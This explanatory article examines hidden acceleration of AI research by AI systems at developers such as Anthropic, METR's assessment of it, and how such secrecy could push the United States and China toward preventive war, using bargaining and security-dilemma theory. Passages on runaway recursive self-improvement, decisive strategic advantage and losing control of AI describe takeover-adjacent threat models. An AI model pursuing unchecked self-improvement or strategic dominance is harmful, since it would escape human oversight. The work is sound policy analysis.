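# Hidden AI research acceleration and the risk of war between rival states

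## What hidden AI research acceleration is

AI research acceleration is the speedup in AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research and engineering. It is hidden when people outside the company doing the work cannot tell how large the speedup is. Scholars of war and peace study it because the leading developers are in two rival states, the United States and China, and a government that cannot see how fast its rival is moving may assume the worst and act on that assumption.

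The most extreme form of the worry is runaway self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a loop that keeps speeding up with little human input. The industry mostly calls this recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote on 30 November 2026 that current systems cannot yet build their successors unaided but may be able to in the near future. So far, AI research is only partly automated, with people directing it and AI doing a growing share of the work.

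### How AI does AI research

Most of the labour behind a new model is fairly ordinary. Researchers write the code that prepares data and trains the model, run small experiments to compare training methods, read the results and decide what to try next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, divides the skills involved into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

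AI is further along with engineering than with research taste. A researcher describes a goal in a few sentences, and an AI agent (a model that can operate a computer over many steps) writes the code, runs the experiment, fixes what breaks and returns a result. There is less evidence on taste. IFP cites a single project, on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

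About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by that month interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported in June that the more code Claude wrote, the more the company waited on people to review it. The share of the work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much faster the whole job gets done. If AI makes half of a job instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before, the job still takes half as long as it used to, however many agents the company runs.

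### Why the speed-up can stay inside a company

Developers use new models in their own research before selling them, and they never sell some models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind Anthropic's recent gains include three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders can test only the models a company releases, which affects how fast AI appears to them to be progressing. IFP noted that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. In the report that accompanied its Haiku model, Anthropic had estimated its acceleration at about 1.7 times the old pace. According to the commentator thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards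 Potential RSI in 2027*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, included newer internal models and estimated about 1.9.

Even caution can widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public sees. In late November, Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it gets better at flagging misuse, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also bars a newly trained frontier model from research on future models, but only for 14 days, and safety work is exempt. A model can therefore help build its successor before anyone outside the company has used it.

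Acceleration can also stay hidden because it is hard to measure from outside. A released model reveals little about how quickly its developer built it or how much AI helped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show the effect of AI on AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In practice, the developer decides what to measure, does the measuring and chooses what to publish.

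### What developers reported in late 2026

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic placed under 1% of its AI research and development at that level in February 2026 and 26% in August. It placed none at AL5. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: the industry has no standard method, and using AI to grade AI's work carries risks.

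OpenAI, by contrast, says it is "making strong progress" toward a model that can do AI research, which it aims to have by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Google has claimed even less. One of its staff, Logan Kilpatrick, spoke in September of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. These three statements can't be compared on a single scale.

The most detailed outside look came on 5 November 2026 from METR. Its staff spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held some 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the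 cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

METR had real access to Anthropic and formed its own view, but its assessment has limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, and the headline number relies on Anthropic's own benchmark index. The assessment also covers only one company. No independent body regularly publishes data on AI research automation across developers, so outsiders cannot compare Anthropic with OpenAI, let alone with a Chinese laboratory.

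The figures in circulation also measure different things. "26%" is a share of work, while "twice" is a rate of progress in what the models can do. A third figure comes from Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model, who believe it multiplies their productivity by 12.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the last two might fit together. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument runs as follows:

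- A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. Suppose the two used to contribute equally: software progress must then triple for the total to double. Cotra's own range is roughly two to three times.
- Software progress itself needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Her range becomes four to nine.
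- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, she arrives at about ten.

Her answer of ten is close to the staff's twelve, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Her answer changes considerably with the weights, as she acknowledges. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty people have giving calibrated answers to such questions.

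The difference between a reassuring report and an alarming one can be small. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to watch for the point at which AI helps it make two years of ordinary progress in one. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned against that view.

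Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in its stock market flotation documents that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. He also compared successive drafts and found that in October Anthropic had warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the event. A week later, the company added that this had already happened. A developer can therefore be late to notice its own acceleration, and anyone who relies on the developer for this information will learn of it later still.

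### Three kinds of hiding

A company can hide its acceleration from the public or from its own government, and a state can hide it from a rival state.

Hiding from the public is the best-documented form. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. A company could redact for either reason without any instruction from Washington.

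AI research acceleration can stay hidden from a developer's own government without any deceit, often because the government has not asked about it or lacks the staff to understand the answer. IFP describes policymakers as "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the pace of change. It wants Congress to pass transparency legislation and to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. When METR's assessment appeared, thezvi urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version.

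Whether a state can hide an acceleration from its rival depends on what its companies hide from the public and from their own government. Beijing can read anything a company publishes as soon as Washington can, so a state cannot keep an acceleration secret unless its companies keep it from the public. A government that does not know how fast its own companies are moving also cannot decide to conceal an acceleration or credibly deny one. Beijing might therefore mistake commercial secrecy in San Francisco for a secret state programme, and American officials who tried to correct that impression might not have the facts to do so.

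American developers are private companies whose disclosures come mainly through voluntary reports, invited evaluators and, in Anthropic's case, the rules for selling shares. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. The Chinese state has more legal power over companies. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file with the internet regulator. Chinese companies can probably hide less from their government than American ones can, but this is a guess based on legal powers. Officials cannot learn from filings about public services how much an unreleased model speeds up research, and they can make little use of their right to request information if they do not know what to ask for.

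### Terms from the study of war

The terms used to discuss what such secrecy might lead to come from older work on military rivalry. *Strategic surprise* occurs when a state discovers, too late to respond well, that a rival has gained an important capability or decided to act. In 1949, for example, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly years earlier than most of their analysts had expected.

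In a *preventive attack*, a state uses force or sabotage now because it expects a rival to be stronger later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq, which had no nuclear bomb, from getting one. In a *pre-emptive attack*, a state strikes because it believes a rival is about to attack. Israel gave that reason for striking Egypt's air bases in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

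*Private information* is what a state knows about its own strength or intentions that its rival does not. For example, a state that has broken its enemy's codes cannot prove it without losing the advantage. A state has a *commitment problem* when it cannot make a binding promise not to exploit power it gains later. A country about to double its army can promise never to press an old border claim, but no court will enforce that promise once the army has grown.

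In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. For example, when a state builds a missile shield to protect its cities, a neighbour may fear that the shield will let that state attack without suffering retaliation. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide it. *Crisis stability* is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It is high when both sides have such submarines and low when both keep their bombers on open runways, where the side that strikes first destroys the other's bombers.

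### The alleged harms and the main positions

People who worry about hidden acceleration allege three harms, one of which is a sudden gap in capability. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but an estimate based on released models could miss a lead that had grown in private. At the extreme, such a lead would give a state a decisive advantage, allowing it to impose its will on rivals who could not resist or catch up.

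Governments can also misread each other's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments can therefore look at the same laboratories and reach different conclusions about who is ahead and what the other side wants.

The last is preventive action by a state that fears falling behind permanently, which can happen even when there is no real gap. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

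Proposed responses fall into four groups. Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, hold that states can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Others trust nuclear deterrence, arguing that no plausible AI lead would make attacking a nuclear-armed rival worth the risk. A third group prefers resilience and reassurance, so that states become harder to hurt and give each other less reason for fear. Advocates of openness would let rivals see how fast AI research is moving, so that governments have less need to guess.

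## How secret acceleration could lead to war

A state that fears falling behind can bargain with its rival or try to catch up instead of attacking. War harms even the winner, so anyone who claims that secret acceleration could cause a war has to explain why two governments would fail to find a less harmful alternative.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how two governments that weigh the costs of war sensibly could still end up fighting. He set aside leaders who are irrational or who make others bear the costs. Much later work builds on his explanation.

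### What stops states from bargaining

In Fearon's simplest example, two sides have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $50 minus $20, or $30, to each side. Any split that leaves both with more than $30, such as $60 and $40, is better for both than fighting.

The result holds quite generally. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and war would cost them cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize they are fighting over. Both then prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Higher costs widen this range. Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize (or make up the difference with money or other favours), that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that there is a true probability of victory, even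 if they disagree about it.

Something must therefore prevent the two sides from reaching a deal, and private information is one possible reason. Suppose each side is sure it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. In principle, they could share what they know and find out who is wrong. But a side that looks stronger gets a better deal, so both have reason to exaggerate and neither can trust the other's claims. A state could try to prove its strength by revealing how it plans to win, but it may then lose the ability to win that way.

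A commitment problem can block a deal even when both sides know everything about each other. A rising state cannot bind itself to today's terms, so its declining rival has to compare fighting now with the terms it will get later. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect to be attacked.

The rising state would rather not face an attack while it is still weak, so it has every reason to make concessions early. Fearon allows for this by letting it hand over the entire prize in the first period. The declining state still prefers war if

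δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and after the shift, c is the damage that fighting does to the declining state, and δ is the discount factor, or how much a benefit arriving one period later is worth today. If governments care a great deal about the future, δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is tiny and a modest shift in power is enough to meet the condition. Fearon thought such cases were common. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

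### Why the speed of the shift matters

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that bargaining fails and war follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival gradually and still have reason to keep its word. But if power shifts quickly, the rising state would have to promise more than it would later be willing to give, and its rival knows this.

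Powell also gives a simple version of the condition. If both governments are patient and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, the rising state's chance of victory has to jump by more than d/(1 − d) in a single period. That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and about 43 points if it would destroy 30%. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough, because a state's chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think that a war between the United States and China would be that destructive.

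Better information about a rival can lead a government to war. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure for years how much Hitler wanted and kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War came after British leaders had become more certain of what he wanted. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

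### Shifts a rival cannot see in time

In both of these models, the shift in power happens to states without their choosing it, for example because one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. A rival that can see the investment perfectly can deter it by threatening to attack before it pays off, so there is no war. If the investment can go undetected, a government may be tempted to finish in secret and present its rival with the result. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Such suspicion was part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, and inspectors later found none of the stockpiles the invasion was meant to remove.

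AI research acceleration looks like a good candidate for this kind of shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory to AI, notes that satellites can show roughly how much data-centre capacity a country has. It is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms run there or what the resulting models can do. This becomes even harder once developers wait longer to release their best models, although a spy inside the leading project would help a lot.

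With hidden acceleration, private information and the commitment problem each get in the way of solving the other:

- **Disclosure.** States normally clear up private information by revealing it. But a state that proves it is accelerating has just given its rival a reason to attack before it is too late.
- **Concessions.** A rising state can normally try to buy off its rival. But a state that has secretly pulled ahead cannot suddenly become generous without inviting the question of why.
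- **Limits on new strength.** Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by restricting the sources of its own power, since this can spare it an attack. That only works if the rival can check that the restriction is real.

A state that is not accelerating is stuck as well. Its denial is word for word what an accelerating state would say.

Debs and Monteiro model governments that decide whether to arm, but private companies are responsible for most of the acceleration now under way in the United States, so the model fits AI less well in this respect. If a government doesn't know about a company's programme, a foreign threat can't make the government stop it.

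### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how suspicion and the losses from war interact. They are not estimates about the United States or China.

Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and the first state holds 0.6 of it. The discount factor is 0.9, so each year's benefits count for 90% of the previous year's, and holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. If the first state goes to war today, it wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and loses 1 from the fighting either way. War today is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the first state.

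If the rival is not accelerating, peace is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the state has no reason to attack a rival it trusts. If the rival is secretly accelerating, the state's chance of winning falls to 0.2 from next year. War would then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the rival, knowing this, would offer terms worth 1. In this case, peace is worth this year's 0.6 plus 0.9 × 1, or 1.5.

The state does not know whether its rival is secretly accelerating its AI research. If it puts the chance of acceleration at q, peace is worth 6 − 4.5q on average. Once q exceeds about 22%, peace is worth less than the 5 it expects from attacking.

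The threshold is low because wrongly waiting hurts the state more than wrongly attacking. Attacking a rival that was not accelerating leaves the state worse off by 1 than peace would, while waiting as the rival accelerates leaves it worse off by 3.5 than war would. So a government that weighed everything correctly could attack when it saw just over a 22% chance that its rival was accelerating, and at that level of suspicion it would be wrong nearly four times in five.

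Higher war costs change the picture considerably:

| Cost of war | War now | Peace, rival not accelerating | Peace, rival accelerating | Attack pays if the believed chance of acceleration is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | about 22% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 | about 56% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | never |

In the lower two rows, the weakened state would lose more than it gained by fighting next year, so its rival does not need to offer it anything. When the cost is above 5.4, the state is better off not attacking, even if it is certain that its rival is accelerating.

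The example assumes that war settles the matter for good and that the winner keeps the whole prize. It assumes that the shift arrives in one step after a year and never reverses, and that the state has to decide now and cannot wait for better intelligence. It also assumes that the rival makes no concessions in the first year and, once stronger, offers only what war would be worth, or zero.

Dropping the assumption about first-year concessions has a limited effect. If the rival hands over the whole prize for the first year whether or not it is accelerating, and war costs 1, the threshold for attack rises from 22% to only about 31%, because one year's gain does not make up for a permanent loss. If only an accelerating rival made the offer, the offer would reveal that it was accelerating. The state would then attack, since it would get 5 from war and 1.9 from peace.

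The assumption that the stronger rival drives the hardest possible bargain matters much more. Fearon's model has the rising state make the demands, whereas in Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, so the rising state gets only what it could get by fighting. Under Powell's version, if war costs each side 1, the rival gets 7 of the 10. That leaves the state with 3 next year rather than 1, and the threshold rises to about 37%. If war costs each side 3, the state is left with 5, peace with an accelerating rival is worth 5.1, and attacking is never the better choice. The 56% in the table therefore depends entirely on the weaker state having no say in the later terms.

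### The argument in writing about AI

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses a version of this argument to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. Those people generally assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military, and that governments understand this. The paper grants both assumptions and argues that an American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, so they would have good reason to attack it before it succeeded. They might launch a limited attack with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that American fear of nuclear war would keep the response limited too. The paper also cites a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states in second place regularly turned to direct military conflict.

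Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. Its rivals might believe they could win, but that requires a dangerously close contest. Or the United States might keep its progress secret, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely because the project's electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers would reveal it.

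Their argument therefore concerns a race that both sides can see. Hidden acceleration is a different problem, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether the research inside is going at its old speed or twice as fast. A rival could know that a project exists but have little idea how close it is to succeeding. This is arguably worse than a visible race, because the rival has a motive to attack and will find it hard to judge how long it can safely wait.

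If spies can steal the research, the leader's advantage will not last, but if they cannot, Katzke and Futerman expect the pressure for military action to grow. They are still fairly optimistic about avoiding a race, because they think each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. A system of checks could therefore work even if it were far from perfect. Similarly, in the invented example, at a war cost of 1, the state keeps the peace if it is at least 78% confident that its rival is not accelerating.

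The LessWrong post is more pessimistic, mainly because of the commitment problem. States have some reason to keep their promises because those that break treaties can expect others to shun them and trade with them less. A state with a decisive advantage would not have to worry about this, so its earlier promises would not bind it. The author personally estimates, without giving a calculation, that a country which developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. The author also argues that accepting a rival's superintelligence would be far more attractive than risking nuclear war if its owner could somehow guarantee to share the benefits and leave other countries alone.

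Rendall and colleagues cover a wider range of dangers, including one close to Fearon's point about two sides that both expect to win. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces, while its opponent counted on that. They also argue that a race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a preventive war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

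### Would the shift be large enough?

The argument depends on AI progress quickly turning into military power. According to Katzke and Futerman, the leap would have to be too abrupt for other states to keep pace, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI improved military strength only gradually, rivals could develop their own systems and roughly hold their position.

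Nothing measured so far comes close to that. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic describes progress on well-specified tasks. Better models would change a state's chance of winning a war only after someone had turned them into weapons or military plans and armed forces had adopted these. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

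A smaller shift makes attack less attractive but does not rule it out. If acceleration cut the first state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5, rather than to 0.2, the threshold at a war cost of 1 would rise from 22% to about 56%. A state may also attack because it mistakenly expects a large shift.

### Would the rival believe it?

Secrecy can keep the peace for a while, because a rival that doesn't suspect an acceleration won't attack over it. That rival finds out too late to stop the acceleration, which is strategic surprise rather than preventive war. An attack becomes likely only when the rival has enough evidence to be alarmed but not enough to tell whether the acceleration is real. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic was arguably evidence of this kind.

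Standard models leave little room for this sort of doubt because they assume that states can foresee how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption. In its model, states must estimate future shifts from both sides' past and present capabilities, and they revise those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than the older models predict. This result is only partly reassuring for AI, because past and present capabilities are a poor guide to a sudden jump, and a rival's unreleased models are the capabilities a government is least able to see.

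Rendall and colleagues add a more practical reason for doubt. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it could also make preventive war less likely, because a government will not fight to stop something it does not believe in. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were *evidently* improving itself in a runaway loop, and a hidden acceleration would not be evident.

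No one knows how long this disbelief will last. Donald Trump has already declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which at least suggests he thinks the stakes are high. Even officials who don't believe in superintelligence could be alarmed if they believed a rival was about to gain a large military advantage from AI, and a single intelligence report might persuade them of that.

### Would an attack stop it?

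In the invented example, war settles the contest completely, but a real attack on an AI programme would probably aim for less. It might destroy data centres or corrupt a training run, while the researchers, their methods and any copies of the models stored elsewhere survived. Rendall and colleagues doubt that eliminating a rival's programme would be feasible, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would achieve this.

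Now suppose that the state in the example launches a limited strike, which may fail, instead of a war. The strike costs 1 in all. If it works, it ends the acceleration and preserves the current division of the prize. If it fails, the acceleration continues. The strike is then worthwhile only if the believed chance of acceleration, multiplied by the chance that the strike would work, is more than about 22%. If the strike would work half the time, the state has to be more than about 44% sure that its rival is accelerating. If it would work only a fifth of the time, it isn't worthwhile even if the state is certain.

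A strike that only postpones the acceleration has to delay it by about three years to justify a cost of 1, even when the state is certain that its rival is accelerating. A one-year delay is worth only 0.45. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, and a government that had just lost its data centres to a foreign attack would have a strong reason to rebuild them somewhere safer and keep the pace of the work secret.

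## Telling defensive AI programs from offensive ones

A government that suspects a rival of speeding up its AI research still has to work out what the research is for. It would have much less reason to attack if it could see that the rival was only protecting its own networks or building products to sell.

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of when states can tell defence from offence. His examples of the security dilemma include the British navy, which kept Britain's shipping lanes open but could also raid other countries' coasts.

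### Jervis's four worlds

According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. If defence is easier, the dilemma is milder. If offensive and defensive forces look different, it almost disappears, because peaceful states can recognise each other and will get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. They can also agree to ban those weapons. Together the variables give four possible worlds:

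| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

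Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the box to its right, since fortifications make attack difficult but the armies that support them can also advance. His examples for the bottom row are hypothetical. If the superpowers kept their nuclear missiles on submarines that nobody could find, the world would be doubly stable, at least with respect to all-out nuclear war. Submarine-launched missiles work poorly against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. If one side became very good at hunting submarines, attack would regain the advantage.

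Governments' beliefs about a technology matter as much as its actual capabilities. Jervis argues that European states could have had a doubly stable world in the 1900s if their leaders had understood their weapons. But he thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how vulnerable their nuclear forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### Where AI research belongs

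AI research clearly belongs in the top row. For Jervis, the surest sign that a weapon is purely defensive is that it can't move. A fort can stop an invader but can't occupy anyone else's land. An AI model, by contrast, can be run by anyone who has a copy, wherever there are suitable computers. The same model can write accounting software for a bank or look for a way into a foreign ministry's network, and the same data centre can serve customers and help design weapons. Research agents are just as flexible, because they work towards whatever goal and measure of success people give them.

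The warning Jervis hoped for depends on states being unable to disguise their offensive weapons and needing a fair amount of time to build them. He thought both conditions almost always held, but neither is safe to assume for AI. A working weapon still takes time to build and test, but the research behind it can change direction without any visible construction.

Two of his other clues also work badly here. He observes that states worry more about a neighbour's new railway if it has no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain it. Data centres have obvious commercial value, so a rival finds a new one less alarming but learns very little from it. He also holds that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Hidden acceleration looks like preparation for an attack by that test, but a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors will hide the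 same things.

AI research is harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that AI might favour attackers by helping them to invent biological weapons. Nuclear deterrence, however, favours defenders. Jervis treats it as equivalent to a defensive advantage because, although nobody can stop the missiles, attacking makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in return. If Fearon is right that countermeasures can protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, the United States and China will both keep this protection however their AI research turns out.

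On present evidence, AI research therefore fits best in the top right-hand box. The two sides can't easily tell each other's purposes, but neither can expect to conquer the other. AI research would move to the left if leaders came to believe that a research lead would let one side disarm a nuclear rival. Jervis describes a similar move. When each land-based missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's, so striking first was unattractive. Putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile could make striking first attractive, even if neither government's aims had changed.

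The two governments may also disagree about which column AI research belongs in. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Officials who think a lead in AI research would be permanent will place it further to the left than those who think they could catch up.

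### A programme that finds software flaws

Suppose a state uses AI agents to secure the software that runs its banks and power grid. An agent searches the code for a flaw that an intruder could exploit. It writes a small attack program to confirm that the flaw is real, then writes a patch and reruns the attack to check that it fails. Other agents study the results and change the training so that the next version finds more flaws. The state has now automated a line of AI research for entirely defensive purposes.

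An offensive programme would do the same work as a defensive one until it was time to patch a software flaw. A defender then tells the software's maker and installs the fix, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret and stores the program that exploits it. A state can also do some of each, by patching its own systems and saving the flaw for use against others who haven't patched theirs.

A state may see that its rival has a large data centre and tight secrecy, and learn from a stolen document that the rival's AI agents have become extremely good at finding security flaws. None of this shows whether the program is defensive or offensive. A responsible defender would also keep the work secret, because any criminal who heard about an unfixed flaw could use it.

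Suppose, for illustration, that the rival initially thinks the programme is equally likely to be defensive or offensive, and that 90% of programmes of either type would show these signs. Seeing them would leave its confidence that the programme is defensive at 50%. If the state then published patches, as 90% of defensive programmes would and 60% of offensive ones would as cover, that confidence would rise to only 60%. To go from 50% to 90%, the rival would need to see a sign that is nine times as common among defensive programmes as among offensive ones.

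Fixing flaws in software that a rival also uses is probably the best sign that a state's AI program is defensive, because each fix removes a flaw the state could have used to attack. But the rival can count only the flaws the state reveals, and doesn't know how many it is keeping secret.

A programme that really is defensive can also make an attack easier. Jervis points out that anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, since they can't be used until enemy planes arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Similarly, a state with well-patched networks has less to fear from retaliation if it launches a cyberattack. A rival may therefore have good reason to be alarmed, although the state running the programme may well mistake that alarm for hostility. Jervis notes that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others.

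### The arms control dead zone

Arms control might help if inspectors could check what a program was for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine when such checks are possible. They change Jervis's question slightly, asking how easily states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They judge this by the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one.

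They add a second variable, integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also highly integrated, they will see much that is unrelated to the agreement. A state might then refuse an agreement it would otherwise like, because the inspections needed to catch cheating would expose its other secrets.

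| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement, e.g. long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreement possible if inspectors have limited access, e.g. warships |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections, e.g. nuclear technology | The "dead zone", e.g. drones and cyber weapons |

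Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies and found that states had reached agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone. Long-range rockets are their most useful case, because the technology moved from one of the theory's categories to another. An attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 failed, largely because missiles and space rockets looked too similar. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in underground silos at remote sites, while civilian space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and limits on missiles became possible. But the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the superpowers, their forces had become more equal and their satellites had improved, so we can't tell from this case how much the visible difference mattered by itself.

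Vaynman and Volpe then placed AI in the dead zone, in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses, which could expose military and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also expect AI to move other technologies into the dead zone. An uncrewed warship, for example, doesn't need the living quarters that help distinguish a crewed one from a cargo vessel.

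Vaynman and Volpe's historical evidence doesn't cover AI research, however. Their 2023 data set leaves out means of production and technologies that only improve other weapons. They say that most of these would count as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that states have never agreed to limit them. But they attribute this partly to states having little to gain from such limits, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that inspection was the obstacle.

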